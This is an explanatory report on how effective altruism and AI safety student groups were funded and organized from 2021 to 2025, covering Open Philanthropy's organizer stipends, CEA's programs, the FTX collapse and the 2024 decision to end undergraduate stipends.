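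The University Organizer Fellowship was the program's main replacement. Open Philanthropy accepted students and non-students, adjusted the pay for part-time work, and let people apply before they had chosen a university. A group could focus on effective altruism, longtermism, rationality, forecasting, AI safety or another subject that Open Philanthropy thought relevant to the long-term future.

Open Philanthropy gave organizers money but no mentoring or retreats, at least at first. It planned to refer them to CEA's accelerator, the Global Challenges Project and the Cambridge group. Bergal also named several useful jobs that nobody clearly owned:

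- writing good materials for groups that weren't about effective altruism
- running residencies to guide new organizers at the start of the year
- holding events for organizers
- introducing promising members to professionals
- finding people who could start new groups

CEA had been doing versions of several of these. Others could now apply to Open Philanthropy for money to do them, but Bergal expected to set a high bar, because bad advice could do harm and waste organizers' time. Zabel worried that her team would make mistakes and be slow, since it had fewer people assigned to student groups than CEA had had. She admitted she had no great answer to this, but was confident the team would catch up. Her worry proved justified three years later, when Open Philanthropy gave organizers' need for more active support as a reason for handing AI safety groups to Kairos.

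The Century Fellowship paid $100,000 or more a year for two years to people early in their careers who wanted to improve the long-term future. Open Philanthropy added $10,000 a year for personal development, health insurance money for fellows in the United States, and seed funding for new organizations, including pay for up to five full-time collaborators. Fellows generally couldn't be undergraduates. Staff mainly assessed the person, so applicants didn't need a definite project. Suggested plans included an international contest, a publishing company and research on AI.

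The suggestions also included leading a student group at a top university, and CEA saw the fellowship as partly for its strongest Campus Specialist applicants. But the fellowship was too small to replace many of them. Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort* puts the two-year cost of the first group at $1,889,027, excluding outside funding, which would pay about nine people at the minimum rate, or fewer with allowances and seed money. Not all the fellows were campus organizers. Ashley Lin, whose fellowship another organization paid for, worked on finding and training talented people, with a focus on India and China.

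Open Philanthropy closed the Century Fellowship to applications on 14 September 2023. Staff had come to think that shorter grants, or grants for particular activities, made more sense in almost all cases, and Open Philanthropy said the change in the funding landscape was not the main reason for the closure. CEA had come close to the opposite view two years earlier, when it replaced one-year grants with two years of guaranteed employment. Both may have been right about their own concerns, since a long guarantee helps someone give up another career but makes it harder for the funder to change its mind.

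### Why truth-seeking came before ambition

Bergal looked mainly for four things in an organizer:

- being truth-seeking and open-minded
- understanding the group's subject well, or knowing where one's understanding was weak
- having enough social skill not to put people off badly
- caring about the group

She treated ambition as a secondary advantage, along with conscientiousness, friendliness, good judgement about activities, taking ideas seriously and being sharp in conversation.

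In its launch post for the Campus Specialist program, CEA had also asked for truth-seeking people who understood effective altruism. But its ideal candidate had a record of getting others excited about ideas and wanted to start ambitious projects, and CEA hoped to grow its Campus Centres quickly. Bergal thought an ambitious organizer with a weak grasp of the subject could be riskier than a less ambitious one, because they would misrepresent the ideas to more people, put off some of the most promising, and have more influence on the movement's culture.

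When a reader asked which one quality she would improve, Bergal chose truth-seeking and said the choice didn't feel very close. This was partly a response to the organizers she was seeing in 2022. Effective altruism organizers had recently had a strong push toward ambition, so most already thought on a large scale, whereas she would have liked organizers of local rationality groups to be more ambitious.

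She also preferred a small core of members having many good discussions to a group that put most of its effort into attracting people. That preference makes sense if a few members account for most of a group's value and weak discussions drive them away. It makes less sense if organizers can't tell who those members will be, because the group must meet many students to find them. Bergal still wanted groups to do substantial outreach, especially at the start of the year.

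Bergal made exceptions for less truth-seeking or less knowledgeable organizers if stronger colleagues wanted to work with them, or if they did mainly administrative work away from students. She was also more lenient in places far from the movement's centres, where few people had heard the ideas, a better organizer was unlikely to turn up soon, and a weak one would have less effect on the wider culture. A year earlier, CEA's rules had excluded a student in rural Zimbabwe from its university grants. Bergal's policy made it somewhat easier for the same student to get one.

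Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 of the first 78 organizers it evaluated directly, or 60%. Bergal said most applicants had met her conditions. That could mean weak organizers rarely applied, or that the bar was lower than she intended, and she thought it plausible that she would later decide the bar was too high or too low. Truth-seeking is also hard for a stranger to judge, and a grantmaker may see more of it in people who argue the way she does. Open Philanthropy could not have learned whether it was choosing well without following the groups of the 31 people it didn't fund.

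### How far the money spread

Open Philanthropy spent $6,798,374 on organizers and their groups from 2022 to 2024. Its list of the places it supported has 135 entries, but several universities appear more than once under slightly different names, so the true number is about 120, in more than 30 countries. It supported all of CEA's 17 focus universities except the University of Hong Kong. More than 100 of the places were not focus universities, including Louisiana State, Lupane State University in Zimbabwe, Hanoi University of Science and Technology, and the universities of Oslo, Cape Town and Tokyo.

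The list had grown. In April 2024 Open Philanthropy reported $5,873,322 and 13 fewer entries, and the list included neither MIT nor Caltech. Their groups may well have had money from elsewhere, such as the EA Infrastructure Fund, so a university's absence from the list doesn't mean nobody paid an organizer there.

The sums were small by the standards CEA set in 2021. Over about two and a half years, Open Philanthropy spent just over twice as much on all these groups as CEA's hiring manager had been willing to give one specialist in a single year. It spent an average of about $57,000 per place, less than the annual starting salary of one full-time graduate organizer in the United States.

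Open Philanthropy didn't publish the amount for each university, so the money may have been much more concentrated than the list of names suggests. When setting pay, its staff considered an organizer's university along with the local cost of living, the role and the organizer's record. A focus university may therefore have kept some advantage even though any university could now apply.

### Was it only a tactical shift?

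CEA insisted that the closure was a tactical change in who funded organizers, not a judgment on the value of the work. There is good evidence that it was sincere. Staff added a note to the top of the old launch post saying they still found the case for top universities "very strong", and the new funder paid organizers at nearly all the same places. When CEA began working with ten pilot universities in 2024, it said it was using lessons from the Campus Specialist program.

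CEA described its own services as good but not excellent for advanced groups. It could hardly have judged the program's effect on students, though, because the program had lasted less than a year and career changes take much longer to appear. CEA's planned comparison of specialists with the accelerator would have come too early for the same reason.

Calling this a tactical shift is less convincing as a description of what changed for organizers. They lost an employer, a manager and a plan for staffed centres, while students at more than 100 other places gained a new source of pay. Open Philanthropy could do without a short list partly because it waited for people to apply, whereas CEA had wanted to seek out organizers for the universities it cared about most. Bergal still thought somebody should look for such organizers, but after the handover she listed this among the jobs nobody had taken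 on.

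## What did the collapse of FTX change?

The collapse of FTX cost CEA a large grant, closed a fund that might have become a main source of money for student work, and left many people in the movement trusting its leaders less. The effect on student recruitment is harder to measure because two other changes were drawing students toward AI safety at almost the same time.

The charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, opened the Future Fund in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps $1 billion, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry. In November FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda, filed for bankruptcy after misusing customers' money. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned grantees that it would probably not honor its commitments. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, is serving a 25-year prison sentence for the fraud (Fortune,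 2024).

### What FTX money had paid for

By the end of June 2022 the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It classed $34 million of this as support for effective altruism, according to Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. MacAskill, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was on the small team that ran the fund. Several grants went to work with students:

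| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CEA | $13.94 million | General support, including conferences, student groups and online resources |
| Atlas Fellowship | $5 million | Scholarships and a summer program for high school students |
| Non-trivial Pursuits | $1 million | Helping students plan careers on pressing problems |
| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | A nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students |
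| EffiSciences | $135,000 | Work on global priorities with French students and academics |
| An organizer at Harvard | $30,000 | Six months' salary for supporting students |
| More than 20 university students | $3,000 to $20,000 each | Summer research and study, mainly in AI safety |

The fund did not say how much of CEA's grant was for student groups. The whole grant was about twice what Open Philanthropy's fellowship spent on student groups from 2022 to 2024, so even a quarter of it would have made FTX one of the groups' larger funders. Little of the fund's other money went directly to campus organizers, perhaps because Open Philanthropy was already offering to pay them.

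The fund could also change a student's plans without a campus group. It gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to recommend grants, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. One recommender read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within a day, and Leach took it over a pending offer from a law firm. A Campus Specialist might have spent years trying to bring about such a change, though this is the fund's own account of a case it chose as a success.

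FTX's bankruptcy estate then sought the money back. Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that legally housed CEA, agreed to pay the estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. The British charity returned $4,246,503 of this, according to a Charity Commission report that Habryka, who runs Lightcone, quoted on the Forum. Most of the $26.8 million had been for CEA and Longview, a grantmaker, and about $2.5 million had been for the Atlas Fellowship. Effective Ventures said that all the settlement money either came from FTX or was used with the original donor's support, so new donations to its projects would not go to FTX's creditors.

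In effect, the settlement cancelled CEA's FTX grant. Open Philanthropy covered some of the other funding gaps. In December 2022, a month after the collapse, it gave the Atlas Fellowship $1.8 million. It also gave £240,000 towards CEA's groups team in September 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support (EVF, 2024)*. Student work had already relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, and after FTX collapsed, student work had no other donor of similar size.

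Most paid student organizers kept their stipends, because the money came from Open Philanthropy. But the movement had planned on money being plentiful. In late 2023 CEA suspended guaranteed stipends for organizers of new groups because it thought the money could do more elsewhere. CEA didn't connect this decision to FTX, but losing such a large donor probably made every later grant harder to justify.

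### Student groups in 2023 and 2024

The new groups in CEA's accelerator didn't fall apart at once when FTX failed in autumn 2022. CEA's *Retrospective* on that term's round reports that, of 54 organizers asked whether they would run another introductory course, 51 said yes and three said maybe. Organizers of 27 groups reported that 55 to 66 students had become highly engaged that term. CEA thought organizers often overcounted, and its "very, very rough guess" was that 15 to 25 students owed their involvement to the program, or fewer than one per group.

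Two years later, CEA was still supporting groups. In 2024, 189 organizers from 34 countries took part in its three-week mentoring program, according to *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team been Up to?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024). CEA accepted 63 of the 90 groups that applied in the spring and 66 of 85 in the autumn. More than 125 people applied for a summer internship on the Groups Team, which made two offers.

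These figures don't show whether there were more groups than before the collapse. CEA had limited its accelerator to new groups, then merged it in late 2023 with its program for experienced ones, so the figures from before and after the merger aren't comparable. Many groups were also fragile for reasons unrelated to FTX. CEA said that incomplete handovers between student leaders regularly damaged groups, and it hired a contractor to find out why.

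Between August 2023 and June 2024, CEA gave 52 groups a modest total of $122,077, about $2,350 each, for costs such as snacks, banners and books. A reader named Jason asked what the whole university program cost, partly so that people could discuss its attention to "super-elite universities". CEA replied that staff were the largest expense, but by December it still hadn't given a total. That month the Uni Groups Team announced in *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes* (2024) that it would not run its usual winter retreat for organizers or its next summer internship, to focus on helping groups more directly.

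The best figures on student interest come from the Netherlands, where about 291 students completed an introductory course at a university group in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%. James Herbert gave these numbers in reply to Leong (2024), in *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?*. Organizers had told him that interest in effective altruism programs was much lower but that there was a lot of interest in AI safety. Leong said groups in Sydney had struggled too, but he attributed much of this to students coming to campus less since the pandemic.

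Other organizers described problems with the movement's reputation. In one new organizer's first year, another student society pulled out of a joint event after its members raised concerns about effective altruism, but didn't say what the concerns were. At the same group's stall, about 200 people came to talk, and one said that effective altruism let the rich feel good while doing bad things behind the scenes. Incidents like these could discourage organizers even if most students had no opinion of effective altruism.

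The wider movement had slowed down. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA? (2023)*, a collection of public data on the Forum, shows that the movement's newsletter gained about 290 subscribers a month before the collapse and lost about 150 a month afterwards. New pledges to give away part of one's income fell by about 70%. CEA's online courses, which many students take, generally had fewer participants in 2023 than in 2022. But traffic to the page introducing effective altruism may have begun falling in February 2022, well before the collapse, and 80,000 Hours' figures showed no big effect.

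CEA responded by describing its student work as "principles-first". A principles-first group teaches ways of thinking, such as caring about people impartially and in proportion to how many are affected, and lets students decide which problems matter most. CEA had tried supporting AI safety groups at organizers' request, and in August 2024 the staff running that work left to form Kairos. CEA said the split helped it stay focused on principles-first groups. The ten groups it chose for extra help in 2024 were to be principles-first.

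### Criticism of campus recruiting

People inside the movement began criticizing campus recruiting before FTX collapsed. *Monthly Overload of EA* (2022), a roundup of Forum posts, listed Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* among its top links for June 2022. Hawking thought student groups were trying to produce more highly engaged people in general, when the movement was short only of certain kinds, such as managers and experts in government. Ordinary jobs at its organizations already had far too many applicants.

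A year later, Dave posted *University EA Groups Need Fixing* on the Forum. He had just resigned as president of the group at Columbia, one of the 17 focus universities. Three months after he joined through the introductory course, the movement flew him to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat, where almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important problem. He went home believing it, but later decided he had accepted the view because of the setting. People at a retreat hear confident claims for days with no time to check them, and newcomers stand out if they disagree.

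He thought that as president he had done something similar to others. In the last week of a course he led, he asked five students which problem was most pressing. Two chose global health, one chose climate change, and two chose AI safety, although neither had a background in AI. He encouraged those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, but didn't follow up with the other three. He thought groups that did this year after year would end up as "factories" for people who worry about existential risk. He also objected to the size of his own stipend.

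Some readers thought the evidence was thin. One said that two students out of five hardly showed groupthink. Another pointed out that people don't need a background in climate science to decide that climate change matters most. Dave himself suspected that he had overestimated how much course leaders influence students, since the ones who stayed may have held similar views already. If so, an organizer's choice of whom to follow up with matters even more. A leader who calls only the students interested in AI will end up with an AI safety group without persuading anyone. Another former organizer described a similar experience, and felt that members who prioritized AI safety got recognition and funding more easily.

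MacAskill replied that it was easier for a group to track new AI safety researchers than to track people who had thought hard and reached their own conclusions. CEA had created this problem at the start by requiring its first paid organizers to report how many members got interviews for approved careers. MacAskill mainly suggested that AI safety should have its own movement, partly because he worried that "AI safety will end up eating EA". One reader objected that people who reached AI safety through EA's principles, as the reader had, shouldn't have to organize outside EA. Another feared that separate groups would make each side less intellectually diverse.

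Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university work at the time, replied that CEA shared many of Dave's concerns. She said one of the most common reasons CEA turned groups away was that their organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding the arguments for and against them. She defended retreats as a rare chance for students to think about big questions and meet people who had acted on their answers. But she conceded that the first few she attended were intense and often made her feel she didn't belong.

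Dave did not list FTX among his reasons for leaving. The scandal may have made readers more willing to listen to his criticism, but the practices he criticized were already in place when money was plentiful. By October 2024, CEA's staff thought that overzealous organizers belonged to the past and that groups were "pretty far from that world right now".

### Scandal, ChatGPT or Open Philanthropy's money?

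Any comparison between 2022 and 2023 includes the effects of three changes that reached campuses within about four months. By early August 2022 Open Philanthropy was funding student groups that had nothing to do with effective altruism. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that made AI a subject of everyday conversation.

None of the organizations that changed their student programs gave FTX as a reason:

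| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| By August 2022 | Open Philanthropy funds AI safety and other student groups at any university | Some people care about these risks without accepting the movement's philosophy, and organizers do best with subjects they know and like |
| Late 2023 | CEA merges two support programs and suspends stipends for new groups | Less overhead, and better uses for the money |
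| August 2024 | Kairos leaves CEA to support AI safety groups | Demand for this support, and CEA's focus on principles-first groups |
| End of 2024 | Open Philanthropy passes effective altruism groups back to CEA | Small grants take a lot of energy, and CEA works more closely with organizers |

CEA and Open Philanthropy had some motive to avoid mentioning the FTX scandal, and a change in funding can affect decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. But the first change came before FTX collapsed and ChatGPT was released, so it can't have been a response to either. The Harvard AI Safety Team existed by August 2022, so separate AI safety groups had also started before both events.

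Zabel wanted the new groups partly because of effective altruism's reputation. She thought people associated it with cost-effectiveness and helping the global poor, so a group that paid its organizers well looked odd. An AI safety group could pay the same wages with less embarrassment, because people associate AI with the highly paid technology industry. So even before the scandal, the movement's name hindered some of the recruiting Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. A year later MacAskill also supported separating the two, but he wanted to protect effective altruism from AI safety, while Zabel wanted to recruit people whom effective altruism might not attract.

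More likely, ChatGPT increased demand for these groups. Dutch organizers noticed growing interest in AI safety, and CEA said it had started supporting AI safety groups because of demand. But some of that demand came from organizers whom Open Philanthropy was already willing to fund, so it is hard to separate the effect of ChatGPT's publicity from that of the funding.

The evidence that FTX drove students away is weaker than the evidence that it hurt the existing movement. Rethink Priorities interviewed university students between November 2022 and February 2023. Of the 233 who had come across effective altruism, 13 (about 6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In May 2023, CEA asked group organizers to rate their worry about how their campus saw them. The average was 3.8 out of 10, and only two organizers mentioned FTX, both to say they hadn't seen any effect. West, then CEA's interim managing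 director, concluded from these and other results that the collapse hadn't changed attitudes very much overall (*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, 2023).

Both surveys have problems. The interviews ended months before Bankman-Fried's trial put the story back in the news. CEA's survey covered organizers who were still running groups in May, so it would have missed anyone who had quit over the scandal. A student who thought less of the movement might not have mentioned FTX by name.

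Even so, the effect on new students was probably small on average. Americans who had heard of both effective altruism and FTX liked the movement less than those who had heard only of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities estimated the gap at about 1.5 standard deviations, with a lot of uncertainty. If 6% of the students who knew of effective altruism lost that much regard for it and the others lost none, their average opinion would drop by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If 18% did, it would drop by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

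People already involved were more affected. When Rethink Priorities surveyed them in December 2022, 38% said the crisis had made them less likely to associate with the movement, and over 30% had lost substantial trust in its public figures or leaders. Their average satisfaction fell by 0.5 to 1 point, to about 7.5 out of 10. West described sentiment as still positive. A commenter replied that scores on such scales usually fall between 7 and 9.5, which would make the drop 20 to 40% of the realistic range. I find the commenter's reading more convincing.

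Student groups draw their organizers, mentors and speakers mostly from people already involved, so a group can shrink because its best organizer lost motivation, even if its first-year students have never heard of FTX.

The Dutch figures count only introductory courses on effective altruism, as Herbert confirmed when Leong asked, so a student who took an AI safety course instead would appear as a loss. If most of the 79 missing students did that, ChatGPT and Open Philanthropy's money probably explain more of the fall than the scandal does. If most of them joined nothing, FTX becomes a more likely cause, as does the general decline in campus life that Leong saw in Sydney.

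## Why were student organizers paid, and why did Open Philanthropy stop paying undergraduates?

Open Philanthropy paid student organizers because it thought a strong group was worth far more than the stipends, and it expected pay to attract better organizers and improve their work. It stopped taking new stipend applications from undergraduates in January 2025. Its staff still believed the pay helped, but organizers had told them that other students often disapproved of it.

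### The case for pay in 2022

Zabel made the case for pay in an August 2022 post with Bergal. She thought the work was demanding enough to deserve fair pay, and that strong organizers often had other offers with more prestige and job security. She had also heard many stories of low pay discouraging promising people, some of whom went on to do things she considered less valuable.

Pay was also meant to improve the work of people who would have organized anyway. Bergal, who answered questions on the Forum as abergal, encouraged students to apply even if they would have volunteered. She thought people generally do better work when paid, and that a stipend shows other students they can organize without a huge sacrifice. She suggested that anyone organizing for more than five hours a semester strongly consider applying.

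One reader suggested that an 18-year-old who had just taken over a group might find it presumptuous to ask for money for an altruistic effort, and that this was especially true of the students whom the money would help most. If so, an open invitation to apply would tend to favor confident students over those who needed the money.

Zabel estimated that paying organizers $35 an hour instead of $20 would be worthwhile if it made a very strong group five percentage points more likely. Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. For one organizer working 15 hours a week for 30 weeks, the raise would cost 450 × $15 = $6,750 a year. This implies that Zabel valued a year of a very strong group at least $6,750 / 0.05 = $135,000 more than a year of a median one.

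That isn't much by the movement's standards. CEA had assumed in 2021 that a single highly engaged graduate would create $2 million of value a year. The doubtful assumption in the estimate is that higher pay would make a strong group five percentage points more likely. Zabel didn't claim to know whether it would, and called the higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years.

The estimate also compared two rates of pay, so it is little help in deciding whether to pay organizers at all. A stipend of $24 an hour would cost $10,800 a year. With the same $135,000 figure, that would be worth paying if it raised the chance of a very strong group by eight percentage points over what a volunteer would achieve. Open Philanthropy could have looked for an effect of that size by comparing paid and unpaid groups, but doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

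### Worries about money and motives

Zabel's estimate explicitly left out several risks, which she discussed separately. One was that generous pay might attract people who didn't share Open Philanthropy's goals. She didn't mind this in principle, because "we're funding work, not feelings". But her team had little capacity to check what organizers achieved, and the results of running a student group are hard to measure, so she had to care about their motives. An organizer motivated by money might leave suddenly for a better offer or use the group for some other purpose.

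She also worried that the pay would look frivolous. Her policy in 2022 was to explain unconventional decisions publicly and not to avoid good ones "out of fear of social censure". She thought this had worked fairly well so far, especially with the people whose opinions mattered most to Open Philanthropy.

Four months earlier, *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (Rosenfeld, 2022) had described how the spending looked to other people. Several had asked Rosenfeld whether paying for his transatlantic flights to a conference was a good use of the movement's money. Others had asked whether anyone seriously believed that sending privileged students to a rented house for the weekend was the best way to spend money. He had begun to hear more objections to the spending than to the movement's ideas, and some came from committed members.

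Rosenfeld also estimated that for every $5,000 or so spent on speculative projects, a good global health charity could have saved a life in the short term. By that estimate, the money for a part-time stipend of $10,800 a year could have saved about two lives. Student groups that teach people to compare charities this way have little reason to object to the same comparison for their own organizers' pay.

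Rosenfeld was at least as worried about what money would do to students' judgement. He imagined a first-year student who reads a free book about effective altruism, then learns that starting a longtermist group would bring pay and flights to conferences around the world. Such a student has little reason to look hard for flaws in longtermism. Rosenfeld had met several organizers who weren't convinced by it but pursued the money anyway. Zabel was mainly worried about people who would pretend to agree, which careful interviews might detect. Rosenfeld's student would sincerely agree, so an interviewer would find the money's influence much harder to notice.

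Rosenfeld still thought that most of the spending was probably worthwhile and that paid roles could open organizing to people from different backgrounds. A commenter who hired staff disagreed that generosity puts people off, saying that candidates more often asked why the salary wasn't far above the market rate, if the work was so important, than why it was so high. But job applicants already have some interest in the work, so they are a poor guide to what students think at a freshers' fair.

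### How much students earned

Open Philanthropy first published its rates as full-time annual figures, although few undergraduates could work full-time. By 2024 it was quoting part-time organizers an hourly rate. The table converts the earlier figures to hourly rates assuming 2,000 hours of work a year, a common convention that Open Philanthropy may not have used.

| Organizer | Earlier full-time rate | Earlier rate per hour | Part-time rate in 2024 |
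|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate, United States | $45,000 to $80,000 | $22.50 to $40 | $21 to $27 |
| Undergraduate, Britain | £31,800 to £47,800 | £16 to £24 | £15 to £19 |
| Others, United States | $60,000 to $95,000 | $30 to $47.50 | $25 to $32 |
| Others, Britain | £35,800 to £55,900 | £18 to £28 | £18 to £23 |

If the conversion is about right, the top American rate for undergraduates had fallen by a third. An undergraduate organizing ten hours a week over a 30-week academic year would have received $6,300 to $8,100 at the 2024 rates. People working full-time in the United States started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month, with up to 25% more for work that needed technical expertise.

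The annual figures caused confusion from the beginning. In August 2022 a commenter asked what the full-time equivalent meant for undergraduates, who could hardly work 40 hours a week, and Bergal agreed that the page should explain this sooner. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that Open Philanthropy's fellowship could pay student leaders "as much as $80,000 a year" and that a group could receive up to $100,000 a year for expenses. The Anchorage Daily News (2023) reprinted the story as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*.

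Open Philanthropy's Aaron Gertler responded in a comment on the Forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023). He said the $80,000 might go to a student who took a gap year to organize full-time in an expensive city, and that most grants were much lower. One American organizer's typical budget was about $7,500, mostly for food, books and an annual retreat. The Post had reported the maximum accurately, but few groups or organizers received close to that much. Open Philanthropy had made this kind of story more likely by advertising a part-time student stipend as an annual salary instead of as about $25 an hour.

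### The decision of December 2024

On 10 December 2024, Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that Open Philanthropy would stop paying stipends to new undergraduate applicants. The change applied to effective altruism groups, which CEA was taking over, and to AI safety groups. Students could still apply until 31 December, and Rose expected those grants to last until the end of the academic year.

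Rose relied on surveys of organizers Open Philanthropy had funded. On average, stipends had substantially increased organizers' motivation, hours and perceived effectiveness, though the effect was "not enormous". Some couldn't have organized without the money. But organizers reported that students on their campuses often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, and some organizers were reluctant to mention the money at all.

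Rose didn't publish the number of respondents or the size of the effects. People who had received stipends had some reason to say the stipends worked, and they were guessing at what other students thought. The survey would also have missed anyone who avoided organizing because of the pay. The reports of disapproval may still be more reliable than the rest, because they went against the organizers' financial interest.

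Rose explained the decision as a way of "spending weirdness points wisely". The idea is that people will tolerate only so much oddness from a group, so it should be odd only where that matters most. Organizers already had to defend unusual ideas about charity or AI, and Rose didn't want them to have to defend their pay as well. He called the decision difficult and said other funders might see it differently.

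This nearly reversed Zabel's policy. In 2022 she preferred defending unconventional choices to giving them up, and thought AI safety groups could pay well without looking odd. Two years later Open Philanthropy still considered undergraduate stipends valuable but ended them, including those for AI safety organizers, partly because organizers found them awkward to defend. Rose didn't say whether the AI safety stipends had met with less disapproval, which would have helped test Zabel's prediction.

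Rose cited Rosenfeld, who had since joined Open Philanthropy, on how often spending came up in first conversations about the movement. Yet Open Philanthropy continued to fund retreats and food, which were closer than stipends to the spending that Rosenfeld's critics had complained about. Rose thought these expenses had a better balance of costs and benefits. That seems reasonable, since a retreat benefits the members, while a stipend goes to the person asking others to be altruistic.

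Graduate students who organized groups outside effective altruism kept their stipends, as did full-time organizers of such groups who weren't students. Rose's original post had overlooked graduate students, and he corrected it on 21 January 2025. He argued that paying them was less unusual than paying undergraduates, and that they generally gave up more valuable alternatives. Open Philanthropy kept their rate at $25 to $32 an hour. It now described typical group expenses as $2,000 to $10,000 a year, whereas its earlier range had gone up to $40,000.

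Graduate students could therefore apply for a stipend if they ran an AI safety group, but not if they ran an effective altruism group. When CEA took over the effective altruism groups from Open Philanthropy, it was paying only two full-time university organizers and offered no part-time stipends, though it was considering them. Graduate stipends for AI safety groups also became less certain when Kairos took over their funding in July 2025. According to its *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos had not yet decided how to pay these organizers, though the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative might hire them.

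### Was it dishonest to look frugal?

Habryka made the strongest criticism of the decision on the Forum. He argued that a funder wastes money when it gives up cost-effective grants to look frugal. He also argued that organizers would have to give the convoluted explanation that their club's principles favored paying them, but the funder had compromised because people found the payments weird. He thought people respect consistent principles, and that managing one's reputation at the expense of those principles usually makes one look shadier.

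Zach Stein-Perlman replied that this was circular. Open Philanthropy would be compromising its principles only if it believed the change did less good overall, and it evidently believed the change did more good once it had counted the effect on reputation. Habryka answered that this reasoning could justify telling people almost anything that led them to act better. He found it especially bad to assume that students couldn't understand cost-effectiveness when the club existed to teach it.

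Stein-Perlman seems right that a funder can treat damage to its reputation as a downside without contradicting itself. The deception charge is also hard to sustain, since Rose published his reasons, including the evidence that stipends worked. Habryka's worry about explanations may apply more to funders than to organizers, because students often ask why a club leader is paid but almost never why a volunteer isn't.

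David T questioned whether the stipends had been cost-effective. Paid organizers might do more work than volunteers, but that doesn't show that the extra work was worth the money. An organizer's main job was to persuade others to be more altruistic, and being paid could undermine that appeal. Habryka acknowledged that he was inferring Open Philanthropy's view. Its staff had told him that university groups were far more cost-effective than most of its other grants, but that claim was about the groups, which could be cost-effective whether or not their leaders were paid.

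A commenter named JWS suggested reading Habryka's criticism in light of a wider conflict between Habryka's organization, Lightcone, and Open Philanthropy's main backer, Good Ventures, which seemed to have stopped funding Lightcone. JWS acknowledged not knowing any of the people involved. The conflict may help explain why Habryka's language was so strong, but it doesn't affect his argument.

### Students who needed the money

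Another commenter, Jason, wanted Open Philanthropy to keep stipends for organizers with financial need, at no more than the usual student wage at their university. Jobs in the movement were very competitive, and running a group was a common way to build a CV for those jobs. If organizing was unpaid, students with family money would find it easier to get that experience. Jason suggested checking whether an applicant received need-based financial aid or was giving up a paid student job to organize.

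The former Columbia president who left the movement in 2023 had already proposed need-based pay or a much lower rate, such as $15 an hour. He thought most organizers came from wealthy families and doubted that the money led them to work much more. Rose's survey later gave some evidence that it did. The survey didn't settle whether most organizers came from wealthy families, because Rose didn't say how many had depended on the money.

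In the comments on CEA's announcement, an organizer named Weronika called her own grant a "game changer". She was her group's only organizer and didn't think she could combine organizing with both a degree and a paid job. Another commenter suspected that few recipients had applied because of hardship. A third commenter thought hardship was the wrong test, because working during a degree is normal. They cited a survey in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid work, averaging 14.5 hours a week, and three-quarters of those worked to meet living costs.

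These students already spent about as much time on paid work as the busier part-time organizers spent on their groups, so many would have had to choose between the two. The same commenter noted that students commonly serve on committees unpaid, but for perhaps two to five hours a week. Ending stipends probably made little difference to groups that could share the work among several volunteers. It was harder on groups like Weronika's, and on any group whose best potential leader needed a job.

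Need-based pay at campus wages would have addressed much of Rose's concern too, since few students would resent someone for leaving a library job to organize for a similar wage. Its main drawback is that it would be hard to administer. Jason's criteria relied on the American financial aid system, while Open Philanthropy funded organizers in more than 30 countries and already found small student grants unusually demanding to run. Rose's post doesn't discuss this option. CEA's staff said they were taking the concern about diversity seriously and hoped to publish more on part-time pay by summer 2025.

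## How did separate AI safety groups take over much of the student work?

Separate AI safety groups took over much of the student work because they could recruit students who had no interest in effective altruism, and because Open Philanthropy and later Kairos gave their organizers money and mentors. Most of the earliest campus AI safety courses took place inside effective altruism groups. By autumn 2025 there were nearly 100 AI safety groups, and many had grown more independent of the effective altruism groups they came from.

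### The case for skipping the philosophy

Zabel argued for these groups in a 2022 post with Bergal. Most of her colleagues had come to the work through moral philosophy, and they had since put a lot of time and money into building the same route for others. She suspected that this made the route seem more natural than it was. If they had first come across a convincing account of the risks from AI, without the philosophy, she didn't think they would have chosen philosophy as the best way to recruit. It would have seemed "pretty niche and overly conjunctive", meaning that it relies on students accepting several claims in a row.

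Suppose students have to accept that they should do as much good as they can, that people in the far future count as much as people alive today, and that AI is the greatest threat to that future. If half accept each claim independently, only one in eight accepts all three. The real share is probably higher, because someone who accepts one claim is more likely to accept the next. But an AI safety group can skip most of these claims. Zabel pointed out that a huge number of fantasy and science fiction stories are about preventing human extinction or stopping someone from gaining total power, and audiences don't need a theory of ethics to see why that matters.

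She also had a precedent in farm animal welfare and global health, which had drawn in many people who weren't committed effective altruists and who did a great deal of good. She thought groups were strongest when their organizers knew and liked the subject. Someone who reads machine learning papers for pleasure may run a much better course on AI safety than on global poverty.

The longer route does help an organizer judge a student's motives. A student who has changed their plans because of an argument about ethics will probably care whether their work does harm, while one who joined for the technical puzzles may take the same skills to a company trying to build powerful AI quickly. The students who started the first well-known group, at Harvard, acknowledged this risk when they announced the group.

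*AI Safety University Groups*, a 2022 Forum post encouraging students to start such groups, gives a more modest reason for separation. "Effective altruism" sounds unrelated to AI to an ordinary computer science student, so an AI safety club is easier to advertise. But the post treats the choice of club as fairly minor, and counts effective altruism groups with enough AI safety activity as AI safety groups.

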